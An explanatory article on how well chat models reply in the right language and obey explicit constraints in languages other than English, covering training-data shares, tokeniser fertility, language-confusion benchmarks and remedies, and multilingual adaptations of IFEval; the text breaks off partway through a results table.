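# How Well Chat Models Follow Instructions and Converse in Languages Other Than English

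## What it takes for a chat model to converse in a language

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text, and a chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and hold a dialogue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Their developers advertise them as able to converse in dozens of languages, and someone who types a question in Turkish will usually get an answer in Turkish. But most of the text these models learn from is in English, and so are most of the published tests. How well a chat model converses in another language depends on how much of that language was in its training data, at which stage of training it appeared, and what the user needs from the conversation.

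### How a model acquires a language

The first stage is pretraining, in which developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each piece of text from the pieces before it. They don't give it rules of grammar, so if it learns to put the right suffix on a Turkish noun, that is because its training text contained a great many Turkish nouns.

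The amount of training text therefore matters, and it varies widely between languages. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web. Google, Hugging Face and others have filtered this archive into training collections. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, compared with 1.35% for Turkish and 0.65% for Arabic, but warns that a count of pages is not a count of text. *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) puts the English share of the training text at roughly 93% for GPT-3, the 2020 model that the first ChatGPT descended from. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) reports about 35 trillion words of English in public collections of crawled text, but fewer than two billion each of Irish and Maltese, both official languages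 of the European Union.

Chat models process text in pieces called tokens. Before pretraining, developers use a sample of text to build a tokeniser, a program that splits any input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Strings that are frequent in the sample get their own token, so common English words mostly stay whole, while words from a language the sample barely contained are split into fragments. Token fertility, the average number of tokens per word, measures this splitting. Hakimov and colleagues ran Wikipedia articles through the tokenisers of nine models and got about 1.4 tokens per word for English with almost every model, and about 3.0 for Maltese. Since developers charge by the token and a model can process only a limited number at once, a Maltese speaker pays roughly double for the same content and can fit about half as much of it into one conversation.

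Fertility is a slightly unfair measure for languages with long words. Turkish *evlerinizden* is one word where English needs three ("from your houses"), so a high figure can partly reflect grammar rather than a poor tokenizer vocabulary. Chinese puts no spaces between words, so its figure is not comparable at all.

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In instruction tuning, developers teach it to respond by training it on pairs of a prompt and a good response, and often afterwards on people's rankings of alternative responses. The range of languages narrows sharply at this stage. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, cite a count by which 73% of popular instruction datasets are primarily English. Filling this gap by hand is slow. The Aya project needed 2,997 participants from 110 countries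 and a year to collect about 204,000 pairs written by native speakers in 65 languages, an average of about 3,000 per language.

For many languages, a model has been trained on plenty of text but few or no examples of a request in that language paired with a helpful answer. Whether it still answers helpfully depends on cross-lingual transfer, in which an ability trained in one language appears in another.

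### Resource level is not the number of speakers

A lower-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, however many people speak it. Bengali, for example, has about nine times as many speakers as Dutch (272 million versus 30 million) but less than a twentieth as much text in Common Crawl (0.093% of the total versus 2.06%), according to *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023).

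A language's share of web text doesn't always match its number of speakers, partly because people do not always write online in the language they speak at home. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but makes up 0.010% of Common Crawl. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, attributes this to a Philippine internet that runs mostly in English. Icelandic, by contrast, has few speakers but a strong presence on the web.

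Most researchers start from the classification by Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*. They sorted languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia articles, which they used as a stand-in for the amount of unlabelled text. Seven languages were in the top class and 2,191, with about a billion speakers between them, were in the bottom. The paper opens by comparing Dutch (29 million native speakers, two million articles) with Somali (18 million speakers, 5,500 articles). By December 2026 the Somali edition had about 14,000 articles and the Dutch 2.2 million, though many of the Dutch ones are bot-created entries of only a few lines, so the article count somewhat overstates the amount of Dutch text.

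Other researchers define resource levels differently. Lai and colleagues classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, with above 1% as high, 0.1% to 1% as medium, 0.01% to 0.1% as low, and anything smaller as extremely low. By that rule, Turkish was a medium-resource language in 2023, at 0.84%, but would be a high-resource one on the July 2026 figure. Üstün and colleagues, following the 2020 classes, had already classified it as higher-resourced. *BYOL* (2026) rejects the 2020 classes because they predate the current generation of models. It counts words of cleaned web text instead, with up to two billion words as "low" and more than 100 billion as "high". *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) lists Bengali as medium-resource by crawl share and, a few lines later in the same appendix, as low-resource among the languages of a safety test. A result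 for "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to use without knowing which languages were included.

"Second language" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the model's or the user's. A model's second language is any language it was trained on less than English, which for most chat models is every other language. A user's second language is one they are learning. A native Turkish speaker who asks about a tax form in Turkish is using their own first language and the model's second. A Turkish speaker practising English is using their own second language and the model's first. An English speaker practising Turkish is in the hardest position, because the model's Turkish may be wrong or unnatural and a learner is least able to notice.

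### Why people expected English training to carry over

Much of the optimism about transfer goes back to *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took two families of pretrained models, BLOOM (46 natural languages) and mT5 (101 languages), and tuned them on many tasks phrased as instructions. One variant of BLOOM, tuned only on English tasks, still improved in other languages, by over 50% on a set of tasks that ask for the right completion of a sentence or story. The variants tuned on tasks in 46 languages, released as BLOOMZ and mT0, improved more. They even improved in languages that nobody had deliberately included, such as Thai, which made up about 0.006% of the BLOOM training text that the researchers searched. The researchers conjectured that the models learn some skills that aren't specific to any task or language.

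That result is striking, but it is narrower than a finding that instruction following carries over to other languages. The model did not have to write anything on these tasks, because the researchers took as its answer whichever of the given options it assigned the highest probability. The instructions were also in English. When human translators put them into the language of the test, BLOOMZ fell from about 53% to about 40% on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing gives 33%. Skill at the task transferred better than the ability to follow an instruction in the user's own language.

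Üstün and colleagues took the more direct approach two years later by tuning a model, Aya, on 101 languages, with English making up only 21.5% of the tuning data. Human raters compared its answers in seven languages with those of an mT0 variant covering the same 101 languages, and preferred Aya's about 75% of the time.

ChatGPT, meanwhile, had gained users all over the world, but had been tested mostly in English. Lai and colleagues tested it on seven tasks in 37 languages in March and early April 2023. On the inference task, it scored 70.2% in English. In Turkish, it scored 57.1% with English instructions and 37.1%, barely above chance, with Turkish instructions. Some of that drop may be due to the instructions having been machine-translated. In Hindi, changing the instructions from English to Hindi lowered the score from 48.8% to 5.6%, far below chance. Misjudging the sentences could hardly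 produce a score that low. More likely, the replies no longer had the form that the scoring program looked for, in which case the score combines errors of reasoning and format.

*MEGA*, from the same year, covered 16 datasets and 70 languages and found the same decline. GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, scored 76.2% on inference in English and 49.1% in Urdu. Translating the Urdu into English first raised the score only to 54%. GPT-4 narrowed such gaps but did not close them. On a story-completion task in Burmese, it scored 77.6% directly and 93.2% after translation into English, so much of the remaining difficulty was in reading Burmese. The language of the worked examples also affected results. Given examples in English, GPT-3.5-Turbo often answered questions in Quechua and Haitian Creole by saying it did not understand the language, but it almost never did this when the examples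 were in those languages.

Later models have made these figures out of date. Hakimov and colleagues had nine models from 2025 and 2026 play dialogue games in 30 languages, scored from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 scored 91.0 in Turkish and 91.8 in English, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.0 in Turkish and 84.4 in English. The tests differ too much to compare these scores directly with the earlier ones, but strong commercial models no longer barely beat chance when addressed in Turkish, as one did in 2023. The gap between languages persists in models whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2, the best of the seven such models in the study, scored 65.6 in English and 40.5 in Irish.

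### One exchange and seven abilities

Suppose an English-speaking student in İzmir writes to a chat model in Turkish because her boiler has broken down. She asks for a polite note to her landlord, in Turkish and at most 30 words long, requesting a repair by Friday. She also asks the model to correct the mistakes in her message, where she wrote *ev sahibimi* (the direct-object form of "my landlord") instead of *ev sahibime* ("to my landlord"). In a second message, she asks for the same note in English for her flatmate. The model can fail at these requests in at least seven ways.

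| Ability | What failure looks like here |
|---|---|
| Replying in the right language | The note for the landlord arrives in English, or slides into English halfway |
| Obeying constraints | The note runs to 45 words |
| Keeping a dialogue going | The second reply asks which note she means |
| Completing the task | She gets advice on dealing with landlords and no note |
| Sounding natural | The note opens with *Umarım bu mesaj sizi iyi bulur*, a word-for-word copy of "I hope this message finds you well" |
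| Translating | The English version turns *cumaya kadar*, here "by Friday", into "until Friday" |
| Correcting a learner | The reply leaves *ev sahibimi* alone, or "corrects" her *bozuldu* (broke down), which was right, to *kırıldı* (snapped) |

These failures are largely independent. A polished English note of 28 words meets the word limit but may be useless to the landlord. A note with the copied greeting is in Turkish, is short enough, and will probably get the boiler repaired; only someone who reads Turkish well would find the greeting awkward. The model can also write an excellent note and still teach the student a mistake in the same reply.

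They also need different checks. A program can count words and, with somewhat less certainty, identify a language. A Turkish reader has to judge whether the greeting sounds Turkish, and to judge whether a correction was needed, that reader must also know what the student meant.

Measurements also show that a model can follow format rules as well in another language as in English and still perform worse. Hakimov and colleagues score each game on the share of games a model plays to the end without breaking the format rules, and on how well it does in the games it finishes. GPT-5.4 finished 99.8% of its games in Spanish and 98.1% in English, but its quality score was 85.4 in Spanish and 93.6 in English. The researchers ran each language only once, so a difference of a point or two means little. The eight-point gap in quality is harder to attribute to chance, and a test of format alone would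 have missed it.

Few tests cover more than a small part of the table. Hakimov and colleagues compare 16 earlier multilingual benchmarks. Three of these score how well a model follows instructions, and one, Multi-IF, has more than one turn. Most of the rest measure knowledge, reasoning or reading, often with multiple-choice questions. A model can do very well on those in Turkish and still fail to write a note that the student can send.

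## Replying in the right language

If a model replies in the wrong language, its answer can't be graded, however well it understood the request. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), which studies how well examples in one language help a model answer in another, argues that whether the model replies in the right language is a more fundamental measure than its performance on the task.

Researchers call an unwanted switch of language *language confusion*. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) describe it at three levels. If the student in İzmir asks in Turkish for a note to her landlord, the confusion is at the level of the entire reply when the whole note is in English, the line when the note opens in Turkish but its second paragraph is in English, and the word when "appointment" appears in a Turkish sentence instead of *randevu*.

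Code-switching looks similar but is a speaker's normal mixing of languages. A Turkish programmer may well write *server'ı restart ettim* ("I restarted the server"), and a model that answers in the same style hasn't made a mistake. Off-target translation, an older term from machine translation, means translating into the wrong language, which typically happens when the system's training included no examples of the requested language pair. Users of a translation system always name the target language, but users of a chat model often don't.

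Marchisio and colleagues test two cases. In the monolingual case, the user writes in a language such as Turkish, which implies that the reply should be in the same language. In the cross-lingual case, the user writes in one language and explicitly asks for a reply in another.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

The Language Confusion Benchmark has 2,600 monolingual prompts in 15 languages and 4,500 cross-lingual prompts, which are written in English and include a request such as "Reply in Turkish". Two automatic checks score the replies. The first runs fastText, a free program that identifies languages, on every line of more than four words. The second looks for stray words. In languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic or Korean, it searches for English dictionary words. In languages written in the Latin alphabet, it only searches for characters from other scripts, so the English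 word "appointment" in a Turkish sentence will usually pass both checks.

The checks give two rates and a combined score:

- Line-level pass rate (LPR) = replies with every line in the right language ÷ all replies
- Word-level pass rate (WPR) = replies that pass both checks ÷ replies that pass the line check
- Language confusion pass rate (LCPR) = 2 × LPR × WPR ÷ (LPR + WPR), the harmonic mean of the two

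If 80 of 100 replies pass the line check and 72 of those 80 pass the word check, LPR is 0.80, WPR is 72/80 = 0.90, and the combined score is 1.44/1.70, or about 0.85. This score is easy to misread as the share of replies free of detected errors, which is only 72%. The harmonic mean is used to reveal extreme cases. A model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English has an LPR of 0.01, but its WPR can be a perfect 1.00, since the only reply left to check is in Arabic. An ordinary average would give it about 0.5, while the harmonic mean gives it 0.02.

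The original scores are now outdated, but they show how much models of the same period differed. The table gives line-level pass rates in percent.

| Model | Monolingual, average | Monolingual, Turkish | Cross-lingual, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 18.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 100.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 71.0 | 58.2 |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3 | 100.0 | 95.4 |
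| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 100.0 | 92.4 |

Meta's Llama 3 mostly answered Turkish prompts in English, and its next version never did. The benchmark comes from researchers at Cohere, which makes the Command models. Every model tested had more trouble when asked to reply in a different language from the prompt's, particularly when the request was part of a long, complicated prompt. GPT-4o passed the line check on 97.4% of the simplest set of these cross-lingual prompts and 82.1% of the most complex.

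The most likely cause of Llama's trouble is its instruction tuning. In six Asian and Middle Eastern languages, Llama 2 passed the line check 98.5% of the time before tuning and 6.0% afterwards. The untuned model continued text in whatever language it was given, and tuning on mostly English conversations apparently trained it to answer in English.

The benchmark cuts replies off at 100 tokens, so languages that a tokeniser splits into many fragments get shorter replies, with less opportunity for error. It covers only single replies in standard languages, so it misses switches later in a conversation and replies in the wrong dialect. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, avoided the benchmark because some of its prompts call for legitimate code-switching and its language detector sometimes errs. They instead had models translate English sentences into languages such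 as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, using only sentences whose reference translation contained no Latin letters, and counted any Latin letter in the output as a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 made this mistake in 0.35% of replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.50% and GPT-5-Chat in 0.67%. The open model Qwen3-235B made it in 5.07%, and put stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 2.27%, which may include some of the same replies. These models are now more than a year old.

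Pass rates also count all wrong languages the same. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes Language Confusion Entropy, a measure based on how a model's output is distributed over languages. It draws on linguistic typology, the classification of languages by structure, and the researchers use it to look for patterns in which languages models confuse.

### Where the switch comes from

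At each step, a chat model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities first. Lower temperatures concentrate them on the most probable tokens, and higher temperatures spread them more evenly. In nucleus sampling, the program then collects the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 75%, and draws at random from that set. Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with the words "the quick brown". At a temperature of 0.3, "fox" has a probability of 77.5% and is the only candidate. At 1.0, its probability falls to 36.5%, so the set grows to four tokens, including the Chinese word for fox, which has a 16% chance of being picked.

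Their explanation for word-level confusion is that when many continuations are about equally likely, a token from the wrong language gets into the set the model samples from and is sometimes drawn. In 15 replies by Command R to Chinese prompts, they found nine *confusion points*, positions where the reply switched to English. The set held 3.6 tokens on average at those points and 1.6 elsewhere. Nine points is very little evidence, but raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also lowered the word-level pass rate over six languages from 97.2% to 86.5%.

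Still, sampling from a flat distribution can't be the whole explanation, because some replies contained stray words even at a temperature of 0, where the program always takes the most probable token. Zhang and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the wrong-language token was the most probable one at 57% of confusion points. Always taking the top token only reduced the share of replies with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 4.2%. A flat distribution also seems a poor explanation for Llama 3, which consistently answered Turkish questions in English.

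A token in the right language was nearly always close behind, however, among the top three at 99% of the confusion points. Zhang and colleagues trace part of its disadvantage to arithmetic. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and computes the token's score as

score = (length of the model's internal state) × (length of the token's vector) × (cosine of the angle between them).

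The first factor is the same for all tokens. The angle reflects how well a token fits the context, but a token can score highly just because its vector is long. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens in the group the researchers call low-resource, which includes Thai, Arabic and Hebrew script. In their example, dividing each token's score by its vector length removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten. They note that vector length can't explain mixing between English and Chinese, since tokens in both languages have long vectors.

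*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) looked for the switch inside the model, which processes text through a stack of layers. It estimated which tokens Llama 3 8B favoured at each layer. English tokens dominated through the early and middle layers, even when the reply was in Arabic or Turkish. The target language overtook English in the last few layers when the reply was correct, but not at confusion points, where the reply switched to the wrong language.

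They then tested whether these points matter by replacing only the first wrong token with the one produced by a version of the model with multilingual tuning. The share of lines in the right language rose from 39.9% to 73.3%, so one token often determines the language of everything after it. In a second experiment, they switched off the 100 neurons (individual units of the network) whose influence at confusion points had dropped most in the multilingual version. Over 14 languages, this raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8%. Turkish improved less, from 37.6% to 57.3%. The average score on a test of natural language inference fell by only 1.5 points.

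Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, give the most detailed account of the order in which a model settles the language and content of its answer. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the model's internal state at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a good run on an unrelated sentence. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying at layers 15 and 16 switched the output to English equally well with either state. From layer 17, the matching state improved the translation, while the unrelated one harmed it. Switches to most other languages began only at layers 22 to 24. The same order appeared in a Qwen and a Llama model, which suggests that English is a default present before the model has settled the content of its answer.

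All three were base models, so chat models may differ. The method also shows only what the state at the end of the prompt can change, and language information may be stored elsewhere. Most studies report language-specific features in the first and last layers, but *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) concludes that they are "everywhere". *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) finds that neurons with negative activation values also contribute to switching.

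### Prompts that mix languages

The right language was obvious in all of these tests, but it is less obvious when the prompt contains two languages. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) tested a simple case by adding an irrelevant foreign sentence to factual questions in English. With a Hindi sentence added, Llama 3.1 8B changed script in 148 replies to questions it had answered correctly without it. In 120 of these replies, the answer was still right but not in English. A scoring program that looked for the exact English answer marked all 120 as wrong, which inflated the measured error rate from 47% to 71%.

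Bilingual users mix languages on purpose, and they seldom say which language they want the reply in. In *Evaluating LLMs' Language Confusion in Code-switching Context* (2025), Oh, Yoo and Oh gave leading models prompts mixing English and Korean, and even the best frequently replied in the wrong language. In *OLA* (2026), a larger study from the same group, Oh, Yoo and colleagues measured how often this happens. They first looked at 335 real Korean–English conversations with ChatGPT and found that the user had named the desired language in only 45.

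The OLA benchmark has two settings. In the simple one, a question uses the grammar of one language and some nouns from another, like an English question about gym training with the Korean words for "warm-up set" and "exercise". The expected reply is in the language that supplies the grammar, which linguists call the matrix language. In the complex setting, the instruction is in one language and concerns a text in another. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article presumably wants the summary in Korean, but someone who asks in Korean for edits to an English draft wants the edited draft in English.

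On mixed-language questions, models did well when the grammar was Korean and very badly when it was English. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 replied in Korean to essentially all the questions with Korean grammar, but replied in English to only 20% to 25% of those with English grammar. When English questions contained Chinese nouns, GPT-5.1 replied in English 8.8% of the time. Older models had the opposite tendency, defaulting to English. In the complex setting, the five models tested were right between 58% and 68% of the time.

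The language of the replies varied with superficial features of the prompt. Replies were more often in Korean when more of the prompt was in Korean letters, and when its last word was Korean. All the models could write in the right language, since they scored nearly perfectly when the prompt specified it.

People don't always agree on which language a reply should be in, so OLA tests models only on prompts that met a threshold for agreement, though a fairly low one. The researchers first turned requests such as "write an essay" into questions, because in a pilot people's expectations shifted with the language of the word for "essay". Six native speakers, three of English and three of Korean, then judged which language they would expect, and could answer "either". The researchers kept a prompt if at least two people agreed on the expected language. Of 299 starting questions, 279 remained in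 the version with Korean grammar and 258 in the version with English grammar.

The judges also had only a basic command of their other language. Someone equally fluent in both might not mind a Korean answer to a mostly English question. But for over 90% of the complex prompts, at least two judges rated a reply in the wrong language as uncomfortable or worse, so a model that answers only one English question in five in the right language is failing by most users' standards. When the cues conflict, the sensible reply may be to ask which language the user wants, which OLA doesn't specifically reward.

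### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to get a reply in the right language is to name the language in the prompt. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) had Llama 3 8B summarise news articles. When the prompt was in Thai but didn't specify a language, 99.4% of the summaries were in the wrong language. Naming the language reduced this to 2.3%. General rules are less dependable. Oh and colleagues put a rule about matrix languages into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to a model. On questions with English grammar, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 22% to 97%, but Qwen 2.5's fell from 75% to 26%.

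Developers can also change the model itself through **multilingual tuning**, which adds examples in other languages to the instruction data. When Marchisio and colleagues tuned the base version of Command R on English alone, its monolingual line-level pass rate fell from 86.2% to 77.8%. With 10% of the data in other languages, the rate rose to 98.3%. The added data didn't help with cross-lingual requests, where both tuned versions passed about 78% of the time.

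**Preference tuning** trains a model on pairs of replies to make it more likely to produce the better kind. After multilingual preference tuning, Command R's cross-lingual line-level rate rose from 78.2% to 89.4%, but its word-level rate fell from 90.0% to 86.9%. Oh and colleagues used pairs in which one reply was in the matrix language and the other was not. With 1,079 pairs, the OLMo 3.1 model gained eight to nine points on English questions with Korean nouns and about 16 on English questions with Chinese nouns, which were not in the training data. It lost four points on English instructions about Korean text.

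Preference tuning can also damage unrelated abilities. Zhang and colleagues applied a variant called ORPO to Qwen3-8B, and its accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 61.4% to 57.3%. Their own **Language Confusion Gate** leaves the model unchanged and intervenes while it writes:

1. A small added network takes the model's internal state and predicts which families of tokens are acceptable next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, or everything else.
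2. If the sampling program could pick a token from an unacceptable family, the gate removes that family from the candidates.
3. The gate never removes symbols or tokens from the "everything else" family, and it always permits the family of the preceding word.

The researchers trained the gate on the model's own predictions after dividing out the vector lengths. In Qwen3-8B, the gate cut the share of translations with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%, and with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 0.1%, without lowering the translation score. It also blocked some legitimate code-switching. On a set of sentences where 38% of the reference translations contained Latin letters, Qwen3-8B used them in 46% of its translations without the gate and 26% with it. The gate allowed 87% of a sample of the model's English insertions that human annotators had approved as natural.

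**Token boosting**, a simpler method from Ukarapol and colleagues, adds a constant α to the score of every token in the desired language's script before sampling. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score, this multiplies the odds of each boosted token against each unboosted one by e^α, or about 7.4 if α is 2. The boosted tokens keep their proportions to one another, so the choice of words within the language shouldn't change. An adaptive version applies the boost only when the most likely token in the desired language and the most likely one outside it have similar probabilities. It therefore doesn't interfere with an English name that the model gives a high probability, but it also doesn't correct a mistaken switch to another language when the model gives that a high probability.

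Compared with an explicit instruction alone, boosting lowered the share of Arabic summaries in the wrong language from 5.6% to zero and of Korean ones from 27.3% to 10.4%. Summary quality stayed about the same or improved slightly. Plain boosting didn't measurably slow generation, while adaptive boosting slowed it by about a quarter. The study covers one fairly old model, which needed more help than most current models would.

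Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, return to training, but only at the point of error. In **token-level policy optimisation**, the model first writes a reply, and the method discards it if it contains no confusion. Otherwise, it finds the first wrong-language token and lists the 16 most probable tokens at that position. It has the model continue each one for three more tokens, to see whether a wrong-language character results, and rewards or penalises the token accordingly. The size of each adjustment is

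A = p × (R − μ) ÷ Z,

where p is the token's probability, R its reward, μ the probability-weighted average reward and Z a constant that makes the absolute adjustments add up to 1.

For example, a model might have two acceptable candidate tokens, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a wrong one with a probability of 0.4. If acceptable tokens have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.6 and the adjustments are +0.33, +0.17 and −0.50. The acceptable tokens share the gain in their original two-to-one ratio, which is meant to preserve the model's other behavior. A further penalty discourages large departures from the starting model.

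The table shows averages for four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters across Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. "Clean" is the percentage of replies without a confused word, and "accuracy" is the mean score on ten general tests. DPO is another form of preference tuning.

| Training | Clean, English permitted | Accuracy | Clean, English an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
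| Tuning on good replies | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 97.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

When English is permitted, TLPO removes most of the remaining confusion with almost no loss of accuracy, while ordinary tuning does the same but loses nearly eight points. However, these results don't count unwanted English, which is the most familiar kind of confusion. The stricter columns do count it, but they also count every harmless acronym as an error. TLPO still does best in those columns, though it loses two points of accuracy.

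These last three methods all recognise a language mainly by its script. The gate puts Turkish and English in the same family, and Choo and colleagues tested no language written in the Latin alphabet. Ukarapol and colleagues included French, but with an explicit instruction only 0.2% of the French summaries were in the wrong language before boosting, and boosting did not change that. Multilingual tuning and a prompt that names the language are still the better-supported remedies for a Turkish reply that slips into English.

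## Obeying explicit constraints in other languages

A reply in the right language can still ignore the user's other instructions, such as the İzmir student's limit of 30 words. Researchers call a limit like this a verifiable constraint because a simple program can check whether a reply obeys it. "Use no commas" is also verifiable, but "be polite" is not, because readers may disagree about what is polite.

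### How a program scores a reply

Most tests of whether models obey explicit constraints in other languages are based on IFEval, an English benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints from a list of 25 types, such as a word limit, a required keyword, a number of bullet points or the language of the reply. A small program for each type checks whether the reply obeys the constraint.

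Suppose the student asks for a note in Turkish with at most 30 words and no commas. The model replies in Turkish without commas but uses 34 words. **Instruction-level accuracy** is the share of constraints that the model obeys, so this reply scores 2/3. **Prompt-level accuracy** is the share of prompts on which the model obeys every constraint, so the same reply scores 0. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% on instruction-level accuracy and 76.9% on prompt-level accuracy.

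These are strict scores, for which the program checks the reply exactly as written. If the model writes a 29-word note but puts *İşte notunuz:* ("Here is your note:") on a line above it, the total is 31 words and the reply fails. Loose scoring allows for this by also checking the reply without its first line, without its last line, without the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, and with every combination of these changes. The constraint counts as met if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. But loose scoring can also pass replies that break the constraint. A 33-word note with a five-word greeting on its first line is too long, yet it passes once the program removes the greeting. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the loose score only as a complement to the strict one.

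Neither score measures the quality of the text. Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAPITU*, a benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese, that a model could meet the length requirement for an 80-word summary of a novel by writing *resumo* ("summary") 80 times.

### Constraints that do not survive translation

The easiest way to test models in another language is to translate IFEval's prompts, but many of its constraints depend on English spelling and grammar. Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi have no capital letters, so "answer in capitals" makes no sense. Chinese and Japanese put no spaces between words, so a program can't count words by splitting the text at spaces. Turkish has both capitals and spaces, but its long words make a 30-word limit easier to meet.

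Required keywords cause subtler problems. In *IndicIFEval*, which covers 14 South Asian languages, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that translating a prompt and its keyword separately can produce two different words, so the program checks for a word that isn't in the prompt. They avoided this by translating the keyword first, inserting it into the English prompt and then translating the rest. Even a correctly translated keyword may have to change form in a sentence. If a Turkish prompt requires *kitap* ("book"), a natural sentence such as *kitabı okudum* ("I read the book") fails because the suffix changes the *p* to a *b*. Requiring a reply to start with a particular word can also make it ungrammatical in languages with a different word order.

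Researchers have dealt with these problems in several ways:

- Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, deleted prompts that made no sense in some scripts, which left 371 of the 541.
- Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *M-IFEval*, dropped the capital-letter and word-count constraints for Japanese and added new ones, such as a limit on characters.
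- Jayakumar and colleagues kept the capital letters but added "Respond in English" to those prompts, which turns a test of capitals into a test of switching languages as well.
- Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MAXIFE*, adapted the checking programs to Bengali digits and to the wider punctuation marks of Chinese and Japanese.

Deleting constraints makes languages easier to compare, but the test then leaves out what is particular to each language. *M-IFEval* and *CAPITU* add constraints specific to the languages they cover. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for models that also process images, argues that verifiable constraints specific to Chinese have still received too little study.

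### How much the adaptation changes the scores

Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of careful adaptation in *Marco-Bench-MIF*, which extends IFEval to 30 languages. They translated the prompts with Google Translate, had professional translators correct them, and replaced foreign cultural references, so that a story about Thanksgiving might become one about Diwali. They compared these localised prompts with machine-translated ones in Arabic, Spanish, Malay, Yoruba and Chinese.

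According to the abstract, machine translation understates accuracy by 7% to 22%, but the detailed results support only the low end of that range. Scores on localised and machine-translated prompts hardly differed in Arabic and Chinese. In Yoruba, average prompt-level accuracy was 22.1% on localised prompts and 19.8% on machine-translated ones, though the difference was 7.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

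Comparing two benchmarks suggests that the gap between a model's scores in different languages can depend heavily on how the test was built. Ojewale and colleagues translated IFEval with Google Translate and had native speakers check the result. On their version, CL-IFEval, the multilingual model Aya Expanse 32B had a gap of 25.9 points between its best and worst scores in English, French and Spanish. On Marco-Bench-MIF, the same model scored 74.3 in English, 73.9 in Spanish and 72.9 in French, a gap of only 1.4 points. The two benchmarks calculate their scores slightly differently, but that could hardly explain such a large difference. Most of it probably comes from the prompts, the checking programs or the test settings, so a gap on a single benchmark isn't good evidence that a model is worse in French.

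### What the multilingual tests found

M-IFEval tests eight models on new prompts in French, Japanese and Spanish, and a native speaker of each language led the writing. For their benchmark, MaXIFE, Liu and colleagues collected everyday questions and constraints from users and expanded the questions with language models. Native speakers checked the translations. MaXIFE has 1,667 constraints of 47 types in each of 23 languages. Programs check most of the types, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grades the rest, such as style and tone.

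*XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with 93 English instructions. GPT-4o wrote five harder versions of each, with one to five extra constraints, for a total of 558 instructions. The constraints cover content, style, situation (such as an assumed role), format and numerical limits. The researchers excluded anything that depends on a particular language, such as capital letters or word counts, and translated the instructions into Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

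GPT-4o, a 2024 model, took four of the tests. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Languages | Prompts per language | What the score measures | English | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-IFEval | 3, plus English | 115 to 235 | Constraints obeyed | 88.6 | 70.4 (Japanese) |
| Marco-Bench-MIF | 30 | 541 | Mean of strict and loose accuracy at both levels | 87.8 | 59.1 (Yoruba) |
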